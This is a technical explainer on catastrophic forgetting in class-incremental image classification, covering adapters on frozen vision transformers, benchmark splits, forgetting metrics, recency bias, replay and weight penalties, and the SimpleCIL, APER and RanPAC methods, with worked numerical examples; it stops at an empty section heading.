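# Catastrophic forgetting in class-incremental learning and adapter-based methods against it

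## Learning classes in stages: the setting, the adapter and the measures

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's rapid loss of earlier abilities when it is trained on something new. If an image classifier is trained on cats and dogs, and then on cows and horses alone, it soon labels cats as cows, because the new training has overwritten weights it needed to recognize the old classes. Retraining on all the classes together would avoid this, but it takes a lot of computation, and the old images may have been deleted to comply with privacy rules or save storage.

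In class-incremental learning, groups of new classes arrive one after another, and the model must classify images among all the classes seen so far without being told which group an image comes from. Much current work starts from a large network already trained on millions of images, freezes its weights, and trains small added modules called adapters. A popular design adds a new adapter for each group of classes, to keep later training from damaging what the earlier adapters learned. Whether these separate adapters are worthwhile is disputed. Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapter, One Pass*, report that a single shared adapter with an up-to-date classifier beat three multi-adapter methods on all three benchmarks they tried.

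### Twenty tasks of five classes

CIFAR-100 is a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class. A common way to turn it into a class-incremental problem, used by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2026) in *From Isolation to Integration*, is to shuffle the classes and split them into 20 tasks. Each task consists of five new classes and their training data, and no class appears in two tasks. The model trains on the 2,500 images of the first task and is tested on those five classes. It then loses access to those training images, trains on 2,500 images of the next five classes, and is tested on all ten. After the twentieth task, it has to pick one of 100 labels for each of 10,000 test images. Within a task, the model may go over the training images repeatedly, and Liu and colleagues make 20 passes.

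Class-incremental learning is harder than task-incremental learning because the model isn't told which task each test image comes from. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, give the example of a model that first learns cats and dogs, then cows and horses. In task-incremental learning, it only has to tell a cat from a dog or a cow from a horse. In class-incremental learning, it must also tell a cat from a cow, although it never saw the two together in training. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, point out that if each task in task-incremental learning had only one class, the task number would give away the answer.

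Van de Ven and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and trained a small convolutional network on them in sequence, with no protection against forgetting. The network scored 61.43% when it was given the task each test image came from and 7.71% when it was not. Part of this gap arises because chance accuracy is 10% in the first case and 1% in the second. But the same network trained on all the classes together reached 78.78% and 49.78%, so sequential training kept most of the attainable accuracy when the task was given and very little when it was not. The 7.71% is below the 10% that a network could reach by classifying only the last ten classes correctly.

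When the task is known, training a separate network for each task easily avoids forgetting. Separate adapters apply the same idea with fewer parameters. In the class-incremental setting, separate adapters are not enough, because the method must still compare the evidence for "cat" from one task with the evidence for "cow" from another.

Most adapter research adds the exemplar-free rule, under which the model keeps no training images from earlier tasks. In the current form of the rule, as stated in *One Adapter, Many Tasks* (2026), the model can access only the data of the task it is learning. Older methods often stored some earlier images. The survey by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Class-Incremental Learning*, describes a fixed memory of stored images, or exemplars, that all the classes share. A memory of 2,000 images holds 20 per class once the model has learned all 100 classes of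 CIFAR-100. The exemplar-free rule still permits summaries of images, and nearly every method discussed below stores some statistic for each old class.

### The frozen backbone and its adapter

The backbone is usually ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. It cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, adds one extra vector to represent the whole image, and passes all the vectors through 12 successive blocks. Each block has a self-attention step, in which the vectors exchange information, then an MLP, a small two-layer network that processes each vector separately. After the last block, the extra vector holds 768 numbers that describe the image x, called its features and written φ(x). A classifier turns the features into one score per class and gains new entries as classes arrive. The backbone's weights typically come from training on ImageNet-21K,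 a set of roughly 14 million labelled images, and stay fixed afterwards.

An adapter is a narrow side path around the MLP. If x now stands for a vector entering the MLP of some block, the block with its adapter computes

x_out = MLP(x) + ReLU(x W_down) W_up

The matrix W_down reduces the 768 numbers to 16, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W_up expands the 16 back to 768. The block adds this correction to the frozen MLP's output. If W_up contains only zeros, the correction is zero and the backbone behaves exactly as before. Training can therefore start from the backbone's original behavior and adjust how far the output departs from it.

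This side-by-side layout comes from *AdaptFormer* (2022). *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) explains that the earlier design placed two adapters in sequence in each block, one after the attention step and one after the MLP. The parallel version is meant to preserve the MLP's general-purpose features while the adapter adds features specific to the new images.

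With width d = 768 and bottleneck r = 16, each of an adapter's two matrices has 768 × 16 = 12,288 entries, so the adapter needs 24,576 parameters per block and 294,912 across 12 blocks, leaving out any bias terms. That is roughly 0.3% of the backbone's 86 million or so parameters. *Expandable Subspace Ensemble for Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, gives the general formula for one adapter per task as tasks × blocks × 2dr. Twenty tasks therefore need about 5.9 million parameters, or about 7% of the backbone. Placement varies between papers, and Dopico-Castro and colleagues fit adapters only in blocks 4 to 12, which reduces one adapter to about 0.22 million parameters.

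### Prototypes, and the pull between old and new

While an adapter trains, it usually has an ordinary linear classifier on top, with one weight vector per class. Many methods throw that classifier away when the task ends and use prototypes instead. The prototype of a class is the mean feature vector of its training images:

p_c = (1/N_c) × the sum of φ(x) over the N_c training images of class c

A new image gets the label of the prototype with which it has the highest cosine similarity, which is the product φ(x)·p_c divided by the lengths of both vectors, so that only direction counts. In a made-up example with two features, the cat prototype is (4, 1), the horse prototype is (1, 2) and a new image is (2, 3). The raw products are 11 for cat and 8 for horse, so cat would win, but only because its prototype is longer. The cosines are 0.74 for cat and 0.99 for horse, so the image gets the label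 horse. Cosine classifiers remain standard. *CLARE* (2026), a method that keeps a single adapter for all tasks, uses one whose class weights grow as classes arrive.

Prototypes suit learning in stages because a new class adds an entry without changing the others. However, a prototype describes the features the model produced when the prototype was computed. If the adapter trains further, the features of old classes change and no longer match the stored means. Freezing the adapter keeps the means valid, but later tasks must then use features that were not trained on their data. Most disputes over adapters involve this trade-off.

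The stability–plasticity dilemma is the trade-off between retaining old classes (stability) and learning new ones (plasticity). *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2023) compared two backbones on the 20-task CIFAR-100 split, one that kept training on each task and a frozen one used only to compute class prototypes. The backbone that kept training did better on the newest classes, while the frozen one did better on all the older ones.

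### The datasets and how papers split them

Ordinary ImageNet photographs are a weak test for a backbone already trained on ImageNet-21K, so Zhou, Cai and colleagues proposed four replacements: ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, OmniBenchmark and VTAB. Most of the evidence on adapters comes from these four datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. The counts below come from *Enhancing Plasticity for First Session Adaptation Continual Learning* (2023), except those for CIFAR-100.

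| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 5,981 | 1,519 |
| ObjectNet | 200 | 26,509 | 6,628 |
| OmniBenchmark | 300 | 89,697 | 5,985 |
| VTAB | 50 | 1,796 | 8,619 |

CIFAR-100 is the easiest of these benchmarks, with 32×32-pixel images of everyday objects and animals. ImageNet-R shows its classes as art, cartoons and paintings, while ImageNet-A contains images that models often misclassify, as *Adapter Merging with Centroid Prototype Mapping for Scalable Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) describes them. ImageNet-A has only about 30 training images per class. ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, and its 200 classes are a sample from a larger set. OmniBenchmark's 300 classes are also a sample and cover many subject areas.

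VTAB is unlike the other benchmarks. Its class-incremental version takes ten classes from each of five datasets, which cover aerial scenes, textures, pets, satellite land-use images and flowers, so in the usual split each task comes from a different visual domain. The classes also vary widely in size. *Dual Prototypes for Adaptive Pre-Trained Model in Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) reports that ten of the 50 classes hold about half of the training images, at around 100 each, and that the last ten classes have ten or fewer each.

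Papers describe a split as "B-m Inc-n", where m is the number of classes in the first task and n the number in each later one. The exception is B0, which means that there is no larger first task and every task has n classes. "B0 Inc20" is five tasks of 20 classes on CIFAR-100 and ten tasks of 20 on ImageNet-R. It is easy to misread as "20 tasks", which on CIFAR-100 would be B0 Inc5. "B100 Inc50" on ImageNet-R means a first task of 100 classes, then two tasks of 50.

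### Three measures from one table

Suppose a model learns three tasks, each with the same number of test images. After each task, the model is tested on every task so far, with all the classes seen up to then as possible answers. The numbers are invented percentages.

| | Task 1 images | Task 2 images | Task 3 images | All classes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 95 | – | – | 95 |
| After task 2 | 85 | 90 | – | 87.5 |
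| After task 3 | 75 | 84 | 90 | 83 |

Final accuracy, A_T, is the accuracy over all classes after the last task, here 83%. Average accuracy is the mean of the last column, (95 + 87.5 + 83) / 3 = 88.5%. It is nearly always higher than final accuracy because the early tests have fewer classes to confuse. On the 20-task CIFAR-100 split, for example, the first test covers only five classes.

The forgetting measure F comes from Chaudhry and colleagues. For each task except the last, take the best accuracy the model ever had on it before the final task, subtract the accuracy it has at the end, and average the differences:

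F = ((95 − 75) + (90 − 84)) / 2 = 13 points

F measures the drop from the best accuracy the model had reached on a task, which can be higher than its starting accuracy. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on the first task goes from 70% to 80%, 60% and finally 50% as further tasks arrive. F is 30 points, measured from the peak of 80%, although the loss from the starting value is only 20. The term "average accuracy" can mislead in older papers. Chaudhry and colleagues use it for the mean accuracy over tasks at a single moment, which later papers call final accuracy when it is measured after the last task.

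A second invented model scores 63% on the first task after learning it, 60% and 58% on the first two tasks after learning the second, and 59%, 57% and 58% on all three after learning the third. Its final accuracy is 58% and its average accuracy 60%, both far worse than the first model's. Its forgetting, at 2.5 points, is far better, but only because it had little accuracy to lose. Forgetting doesn't measure how well a model learns new tasks in the first place. Chaudhry and colleagues call the failure to learn them intransigence. They measure it on the task just learned, as the gap in accuracy between a reference model trained on all the data so far and the incremental model.

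A method can have low forgetting and still finish with low accuracy. The 2023 survey by Zhou, Wang and colleagues compared older methods, which keep exemplars and use no adapters, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 50 classes learned first and the rest ten at a time. BiC, which rescales the scores of old and new classes, had a forgetting of −4.5 points, meaning that accuracy on earlier tasks ended above its previous best. MEMO, which enlarges the network as it learns, had a forgetting of 6.6 points. Yet MEMO finished at 70.2% accuracy, while BiC finished at 49.9% with an intransigence of 57.5 points. This is an extreme case. In the survey, low forgetting and high final accuracy usually go together, as expected, since forgetting is calculated partly from final accuracy.

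The features of a backbone with no adapter never change, so later training cannot overwrite them, but they also cannot adapt to new classes. On ImageNet-R split into ten tasks, Dopico-Castro and colleagues measured a final accuracy of 65.3% for such a backbone and 80.4% for their shared adapter, which keeps learning throughout.

*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) objects that F counts simple confusion between similar classes as forgetting. A model may label a dog correctly when the alternatives are four other classes and mislabel it once wolves are added, even though its features for that dog are unchanged. For the same reason, F can be well above zero for separate adapters even when no old weight has changed. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) goes further and treats forgetting as a loss of information that accuracy alone cannot capture.

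## Training one network on each new task in turn

The simplest way to learn classes in stages is to keep training the same network on the newest data. Psychologists who used neural networks as models of human memory tried this in the late 1980s and found that the networks forgot far faster than people do.

### Seventeen sums, then seventeen more

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9). Once it had learned them all, they trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2 and kept testing it on the first set. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that correct answers to the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the new ones, and to 1% after five more. By 15 trials the network got every old sum wrong. It even got 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 wrong at first,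 although they are in both sets.

People forget too, but more slowly. In an earlier experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar pair of lists, one after the other, and it forgot the first list almost at once. The network could learn both lists when it trained on them together, so the forgetting came from learning them in sequence rather than from a lack of capacity.

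Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested whether networks could recognize items they had studied one after another. The networks rapidly forgot items they had learned well. Their ability to tell studied items from new ones also declined or fluctuated as learning went on, instead of steadily improving.

Both studies used a strict test, counting an item as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg later measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. Relearning was often very quick, so some of the knowledge must have survived, although French notes that later work found cases where it was not so easy. Similarly, in image-classification networks, low accuracy on old classes can mean that the features have lost the relevant information, or only that the classifier no longer uses it correctly.

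### Overwritten weights and drifting features

French traces the problem to the single set of weights that all items share, which is also what lets a network generalize. How much damage a new item does depends on how far it overlaps with the old ones. Take a single output unit that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. Its weights are (1, 1), and for an old item with inputs (1, 1) it correctly outputs 2. A new item with inputs (1, 0) should give 0 but gives 1. Training reduces the first weight to 0, which corrects the new item and cuts the old item's output to 1. In general, one step of gradient descent on the squared error of a new item changes the old item's output by

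−η × error × (x_new · x_old)

where η is the learning rate and the error is the output minus the target. If the product of the two input vectors is zero, the old item is safe. Suppose the new item is (1, −1) instead and should give 2. Training then moves the weights to (2, 0). Both weights have changed, yet the old item still gives 2.

Early remedies therefore tried to reduce overlap. French's method made fewer hidden units respond strongly to each item. This sparse coding significantly reduced forgetting when there were not too many items, but it made networks worse at generalizing to new examples. Using a separate adapter for each task takes the idea further, because the tasks then share no trainable parameters in the backbone.

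In *Class-incremental learning: survey and performance evaluation on image classification*, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) list changes in a deep classifier's weights and changes in what the network computes as separate causes of forgetting. As the example of (1, −1) shows, weights can change without harming old items, so a method that protects the network's outputs leaves more freedom to learn than one that protects every weight.

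When the features of old classes move, which is called feature drift, a classifier can fail even if its own weights stay fixed. For example, a classifier might have the weight vector (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs, and a typical cat might have features (3, 1). The scores are then 3 for cat and 1 for dog. If training on cows and horses changes the backbone so that the same cat has features (1, 2), the scores become 1 and 2, and the classifier labels the cat a dog. If dogs have moved to around (1, 4), a newly fitted classifier could still easily tell the two apart, but fitting one requires old images or up-to-date statistics about them.

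### Why recent classes win

A network trained in sequence tends to give old images the labels of recent classes, an error known as recency bias. It follows from the way classifiers usually learn. Write φ for the features of an image and w_c for the classifier's weight vector for class c, so that the class has the score s_c = w_c·φ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

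p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

For an image whose true class is y, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p_y = −s_y + log Σ_k exp(s_k)

Its derivative with respect to the score of a wrong class c is p_c, and with respect to the score of the true class it is p_y − 1. Since s_c = w_c·φ, the gradient for the weight vector of a wrong class is p_c φ, and a training step makes the change

w_c ← w_c − η p_c φ

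For a cow image, "cat" is a wrong class, and the gradient on its score is p_c. Because p_c is always above zero, every cow image lowers the cat score for images with those features. Only cat images would raise it, because their gradient, p_y − 1, has the opposite sign, but the current task contains no cat images. *SS-IL* (Ahn, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) identified the gradient p_c as the root cause of recency bias.

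A small example shows how fast forgetting happens. The old class "cat" has the weight vector (2, 0), and the new class "cow" starts at (0, 0). A cat image has the fixed features (2, 1), and a cow image has the fixed features (1, 1). The network trains only on the cow image, with a learning rate of 0.5.

| | Cow image: cat score | Cow image: cow score | Cat image: cat score | Cat image: cow score |
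|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| After step 1 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 2.68 | 1.32 |
| After step 2 | 0.56 | 1.44 | 1.84 | 2.16 |
| After step 3 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 2.60 |

The probability of "cat" for the cow image starts at 0.88, so the first step subtracts 0.5 × 0.88 × (1, 1) = (0.44, 0.44) from the cat vector and adds the same amount to the cow vector. After two steps, the network labels the cow image correctly but also labels the cat image as a cow. Later steps get smaller as p_c shrinks, but they never reverse direction.

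The cat image's cat score changes by −η p_c times the dot product of its feature vector and the cow image's, so the score falls when their features overlap. Features that come out of a ReLU, as in the analysis by Lin, Feng and Lee (2026) in *DLER*, are never negative, so their dot product cannot be negative either. A vision transformer's features can be negative, so the score of an old class may rise for images that look very different from the new ones.

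A cosine classifier, which ignores the length of the weight vectors, did not remove the bias toward new classes in an experiment by Lin and colleagues. They split CIFAR-100 into two tasks of 50 classes and trained networks in a single pass, with a memory of 5,000 stored images. An ordinary classifier scored 17.7% on the first 50 classes and 36.9% on the second 50. A cosine classifier scored 14.9% and 38.9%, a slightly wider gap. In both networks, the weight vectors of the old classes were longer on average than those of the new ones, and the bias was mostly in the vectors' directions.

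Changing the loss tests the gradient explanation more directly. If the softmax includes only the classes of the current task, a cow image has no effect on the classifier's weights for "cat". Masana and colleagues found that a network fine-tuned without stored images forgets significantly less with this loss. A version that includes only the classes in the current batch is still in use, and *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) lists it among the standard tricks against recency bias. The drawback is that training compares cows with horses but never with cats, so nothing ensures that a cow image scores higher for "cow" than for "cat".

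### Classes that never meet in training

Guo, Liu and Zhao (2023), in *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning*, argue that a network with no data from old classes has no way to establish the boundary between them and new ones. Even a network that forgot nothing would have this problem, but they say earlier research had treated forgetting as almost the only difficulty.

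In the cat and cow example, some weights classify both images correctly, such as (1, −1) for cat and (0, 0.5) for cow, but nothing in training on the cow image alone favors them. If the network takes one step on the cat image after its second step on the cow image, it classifies the cat image correctly again, with scores of 3.29 for cat and 0.71 for cow. However, it again mistakes the cow image for a cat, by 1.43 to 0.57. The network reaches weights that classify both images correctly only if it trains on both repeatedly.

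The features have the same weakness as the classifier. The gradient passes back into the layers that produce them, and *PCR* (2023) explains that this makes those layers focus on whatever distinguishes the current class from the others it is compared with. In an example from Zhou, Sun and colleagues, a first task with cats leads to features for beards and stripes, but a later task with birds needs features for beaks and feathers. Features that separate cats from dogs, and others that separate cows from horses, may still separate cats from cows poorly. Separate adapters also have this problem, since none of them trains on both cats and cows.

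### Fine-tuning a pre-trained backbone

The early networks started from random weights, so there was some reason to hope that pre-training would solve the problem. French describes work by McRae and Hetherington, who pre-trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain. The network then learned new items without catastrophic interference, presumably because they resembled what it had already learned.

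A vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K has had much more of this preparation, but it still forgets. Zhou, Sun and colleagues included two simple baselines on ViT-B/16 in their 2024 paper on EASE, a method that uses one adapter per task. One baseline fine-tunes the whole network on each task in turn, and the other freezes the backbone and keeps training a single shared adapter. The table gives the baselines' final accuracy in percent, along with that of LwF, an older method meant to preserve the network's previous outputs. None of the three stores old images.

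| Dataset | Tasks | Whole network | One shared adapter | LwF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 20.17 | 49.32 | 41.07 |
| ImageNet-R | 40 | 10.79 | 40.28 | 26.47 |
| ImageNet-A | 10 | 14.51 | 41.10 | 26.84 |
| ObjectNet | 20 | 8.73 | 35.95 | 20.65 |
| OmniBenchmark | 10 | 10.57 | 50.53 | 33.95 |
| VTAB | 5 | 21.25 | 45.12 | 27.54 |

Fine-tuning reaches a final accuracy of 20.17% on CIFAR-100. A network that recognized only the last five classes would score at most 5%, so the fine-tuned network retains some knowledge of earlier tasks. On all six datasets, the shared adapter more than doubles fine-tuning's final accuracy. It also beats LwF on each one, which suggests that limiting how much of the network can change helps more than trying to keep its outputs steady during training.

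The shared adapter gets about half of the CIFAR-100 test images wrong. The same backbone with no adapter, classifying by class means, reaches 81.26% accuracy, so this kind of sequential training is much worse than leaving the features unchanged. How much of the lost accuracy comes from overwritten weights, drifting features, recency bias or missing boundaries can't be determined from the overall scores, because all four can act at once. Pre-training helps mainly with the features, and it gives the classifier no comparisons between the new classes to learn from.

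### Replay, distillation and weight penalties

Before adapters, most methods kept training the whole network and tried to limit forgetting. The most direct is replay, which stores some old images and mixes them into later training. Training on stored cat images raises the cat score, which training on cow images keeps lowering, and also lets the network learn the boundary between the two classes.

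Replay with a small memory only partly fixes this. Guo and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and trained on ten new images and ten stored ones at each step. By the last task, each step included on average one image per new class but only one for every nine old classes, so the old classes still received more downward pushes than upward ones. Using equal numbers of images per class did not fully restore the balance. The network had already trained on the stored images many times and fitted them closely, so they produced much weaker gradients than the new ones.

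Ahn and colleagues saw a similar bias on ImageNet split into ten tasks of 100 classes each. Even with 10,000 stored images, the network assigned most images from earlier tasks to the latest task. To correct this, they computed separate softmaxes for old and new classes, so that new images no longer lower the scores of old classes.

Replay can work well with a pre-trained backbone. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four methods that stored 20 images per class on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, half as many tasks as in the table above. Final accuracy ranged from 73.87% for iCaRL, an early replay method, to 84.91% for FOSTER, which also adds new networks as it learns. The exemplar-free rule excludes all four because they store images. A method can follow the rule by storing the mean and spread of each class's features instead, then generating artificial features from them. Tscheschner, Veas and Masana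 (2025) note in *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* that the feature extractor must then stay frozen or nearly so, or the stored statistics go out of date.

Distillation needs no old images. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps a copy of the network from before the new task. It runs each new image through both networks and penalizes differences between their probabilities for the old classes. For example, if the old network assigns a cow image 80% to cat and 20% to dog, the new network is trained to match those probabilities. This counters drift in the outputs, at least for images like the new ones.

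LwF's penalty does much less to reduce recency bias. LwF computes these probabilities separately within each old task, and a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If training lowers the cat and dog scores by the same amount, their probabilities remain 80% and 20% and the penalty is zero, even if "cow" now scores higher than both on every cat image. A single softmax over all the old classes has the same flaw because it also omits the new classes, and it passes on the old network's own recency bias. Ahn and colleagues found that the old network assigned most new images to its most recent task, and in their tests, distilling from it could give worse results than simple fine-tuning.

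Weight penalties try to prevent the overwriting itself. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, adds this term to the loss:

½ Σ_i Ω_i (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

Here θ_i is a weight, θ_i,old is its value at the end of the previous task, and Ω_i measures how important it was for that task. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value. Moving a weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.25 if its importance is 10 but only 0.0125 if its importance is 0.1, so training mainly changes weights that the old task hardly used. Penalizing all weights equally would be too restrictive, and the network could retain its performance on the old task only by failing to learn the new one.

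EWC estimates each weight's importance from squared gradients on the old task. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) finds that these gradients can vanish, which makes EWC underestimate how much important weights matter. The derivation above suggests why. When a trained network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that class's score is only −0.01, and its square is 0.0001. The examples that the network classifies most confidently therefore add almost nothing to the importance estimates that EWC uses to protect weights. A corrected version, EWC-DR, consistently outperformed the original.

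In the tests by Masana and colleagues, methods that preserve outputs or features did better than weight penalties when no old images were available. In some settings, weight penalties did better when each method was combined with stored images. This makes sense because a penalty can preserve the weights used to recognize cats, but it doesn't provide the information needed to distinguish cats from cows, which stored images do.

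## Adapting once and then freezing: SimpleCIL, APER and RanPAC

A direct way to prevent overwriting is to stop training the features. A method can train them only on the first task, or not at all, and then add only to the classifier for later tasks.

### Class means with and without an adapter

SimpleCIL computes each class's prototype on the unmodified pre-trained backbone, without any training, and labels test images by their cosine similarity to the prototypes. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* to measure how useful the pre-trained features already are. A new class never changes an older prototype, so the division into tasks has no effect on the final classifier. On ImageNet-R, Zhou and colleagues report a final accuracy of 54.55% after 40 tasks, and Wang, Zhou and Ye (2025) report the same accuracy after ten tasks in *Integrating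 Task-Specific and Universal Adapters for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning*.

The paper by Zhou and colleagues also introduced APER, short for "adapt and merge" and first released as ADAM. APER trains an adapter on the first task and then freezes it. From then on, each image goes through the backbone twice, once with the adapter and once without, and APER joins the two feature vectors end to end:

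[φ*(x), φ(x)]

φ* stands for the adapted features and φ for the original ones. The joint vector has 1,536 numbers, and classification again uses class means and cosine similarity. APER keeps the original features because training on the first task can erase features that are useful only for later classes.

If the adapter learned nothing, the two halves would be equal and APER would make the same predictions as SimpleCIL. Zhou and colleagues call SimpleCIL's performance a guaranteed lower bound for APER, but in their own results APER sometimes scores lower. A version that fine-tunes the whole network instead of an adapter on the first task scores 65.03% on OmniBenchmark, against 73.15% for SimpleCIL. The adapter version is safer, never falling more than 0.03 points below SimpleCIL on the seven datasets of their main comparison.

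### RanPAC's random features and closed-form classifier

*RanPAC* (McDonnell, Gong and colleagues, 2023) also trains an adapter on the first task and then freezes it, but replaces the class means with a stronger classifier. It uses only the adapted features, because concatenating them with the original features helped little.

The first step expands the features. Let f be an image's feature vector, written as a row of 768 numbers. RanPAC multiplies it by a matrix W of random numbers, 768 rows by 10,000 columns, and sets negative results to zero:

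h = ReLU(f W)

RanPAC draws W once and never trains it, so learning new tasks can't overwrite it. Each of the 10,000 entries of h is a random mixture of the original features, with negative values set to zero. Without this nonlinearity, h would be a linear function of f, and a linear classifier on h could do no more than one on f. McDonnell and colleagues confirmed that even a very large projection brings no gain without the nonlinearity. With it, the classifier can respond to combinations of features, such as two that indicate a class only when both are high.

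The projection also has to be large. On CIFAR-100 with no adapter, 800 random features gave 86.2% accuracy, slightly worse than the 87.0% without any projection, while 10,000 gave 88.8%.

In the second step, RanPAC goes through the training images once and updates two running sums. Let y be an image's label, written as a row with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. The sums over all images are

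G = Σ hᵀh

C = Σ hᵀy

Each column of C is the sum of h over one class's images, which is that class's prototype before division by the number of images. G is a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix whose entries measure how strongly each pair of random features occurs together across the images of all classes.

After each task, RanPAC computes the classifier's weights:

V = (G + λI)⁻¹ C

I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. For each test image, the model computes hV, which contains one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score.

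The formula for V is the exact solution of ridge regression, which looks for the weights that minimize

Σ ‖hV − y‖² + λ‖V‖²

The first term is the squared error between scores and labels, and the second keeps the weights small. Setting the derivative to zero gives (G + λI)V = C, so gradient descent isn't needed. To choose λ, RanPAC holds back 20% of the current task's training images, tries 17 values from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁸, and picks the one with the smallest squared error on the held-back images.

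McDonnell and colleagues found that the prototypes (class means) of different ImageNet-R classes are highly correlated, so an image can have a high cosine similarity to many wrong classes. Multiplying by the inverse of G corrects this by giving less weight to directions that most images share. Even without the random projection, it raised accuracy on the ImageNet-R training images from 64% to 75%.

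### Why the order of tasks drops out

G and C are sums over images, so they can be accumulated one task at a time, in any order. For a given λ, V depends on the data only through these two sums. Training on 20 tasks in turn therefore gives the same classifier as training on all the images at once. Each new class adds a column to C. Earlier images have the label 0 for that class, so they would have added only zeros to the column.

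The cat and cow images from the gradient-descent example, with features (2, 1) and (1, 1), illustrate this. For simplicity, the calculation here omits the random projection and uses a λ of almost zero. The cat image adds the rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) to G, and (2, 1) to the cat column of C. Solving at this point gives cat weights of (0.4, 0.2). With these weights, the cat image scores 1 for "cat", but the cow image would also score 0.6 for "cat".

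The cow image then adds the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) to G, which becomes (5, 3) and (3, 2), and adds (1, 1) to the new cow column of C. The solution changes to (1, −1) for cat and (−1, 2) for cow. Each image now scores 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, even though the two classes were never trained together. Gradient descent on the cow image alone soon mislabelled the cat. Ridge regression also changes the cat weights when the cow arrives, but G retains the information from the cat image needed to change them correctly.

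All of this requires fixed features, because G and C, like prototypes, go out of date if the adapter trains further. λ is a small exception, because RanPAC chooses it using only the current task, so the last task can have a slight influence. This hardly matters in practice. McDonnell and colleagues ran RanPAC without an adapter on three random assignments of classes to tasks, each with a new random projection. Final accuracy was identical on datasets with classes of equal size and nearly identical on the others.

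Earlier the same year, Panos, Kobe and colleagues (2023), in *First Session Adaptation*, built a similar method on linear discriminant analysis, which compares class means after correcting for the covariance of the features. They update the covariance exactly from running sums of the features and of their products, plus a count of images. Their matrix is only as wide as the feature vector, whereas RanPAC's G has 100 million entries, more than the backbone has parameters. RanPAC must keep G as long as new tasks may arrive.

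### What comes from the features and what from the classifier

Wang and colleagues compared the three methods on the same backbone, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. The table shows final accuracy in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | ImageNet-A, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCIL | 81.26 | 54.55 | 48.91 |
| APER | 85.15 | 67.95 | 49.37 |
| RanPAC | 90.62 | 77.94 | 61.82 |

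Liu and colleagues report the same scores to the second decimal in their 2026 table, so they probably copied them instead of measuring them again. They also report that fine-tuning the whole network on each ImageNet-R task in turn ends at 22.78%, less than half of what SimpleCIL reaches with no training.

SimpleCIL and APER use the same classifier, so the adapted features must account for APER's gains of 3.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.4 on ImageNet-R. The larger gain on ImageNet-R makes sense because its cartoons and paintings differ more from the photographs used in pre-training than CIFAR-100's images do. On ImageNet-A the adapter adds only half a point, perhaps because the first task has just 600 or so images.

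RanPAC differs from APER in several ways. To separate the effects of these differences, McDonnell and colleagues tested each classifier with and without the first-task adapter, on ten tasks. They used two versions of ViT-B/16, one fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with those above.

| Classifier | CIFAR-100, no adapter | CIFAR-100, adapter | ImageNet-R, no adapter | ImageNet-R, adapter |
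|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 83.4 | 87.8 | 61.2 | 70.1 |
| Ridge regression | 87.0 | 90.6 | 67.6 | 73.9 |
| Ridge regression on random features | 89.0 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 77.9 |

The better classifier alone gains more than the adapter alone on both datasets, with 5.6 points against 4.4 on CIFAR-100 and 10.6 against 8.9 on ImageNet-R. Together they gain less than the sum of their separate gains, so they partly fix the same errors.

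The difference is far larger on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models. Classifying by class means scores 37.7%, and the adapter raises this to 40.5%. Ridge regression on the original features, with neither adapter nor random projection, reaches 62.2%. The frozen features therefore contain a lot of information about car models that is lost when classifying by class means. This makes SimpleCIL's accuracy a poor measure of what a backbone's features contain, although SimpleCIL was originally meant to measure this.

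### When the first task is small or unlike the rest

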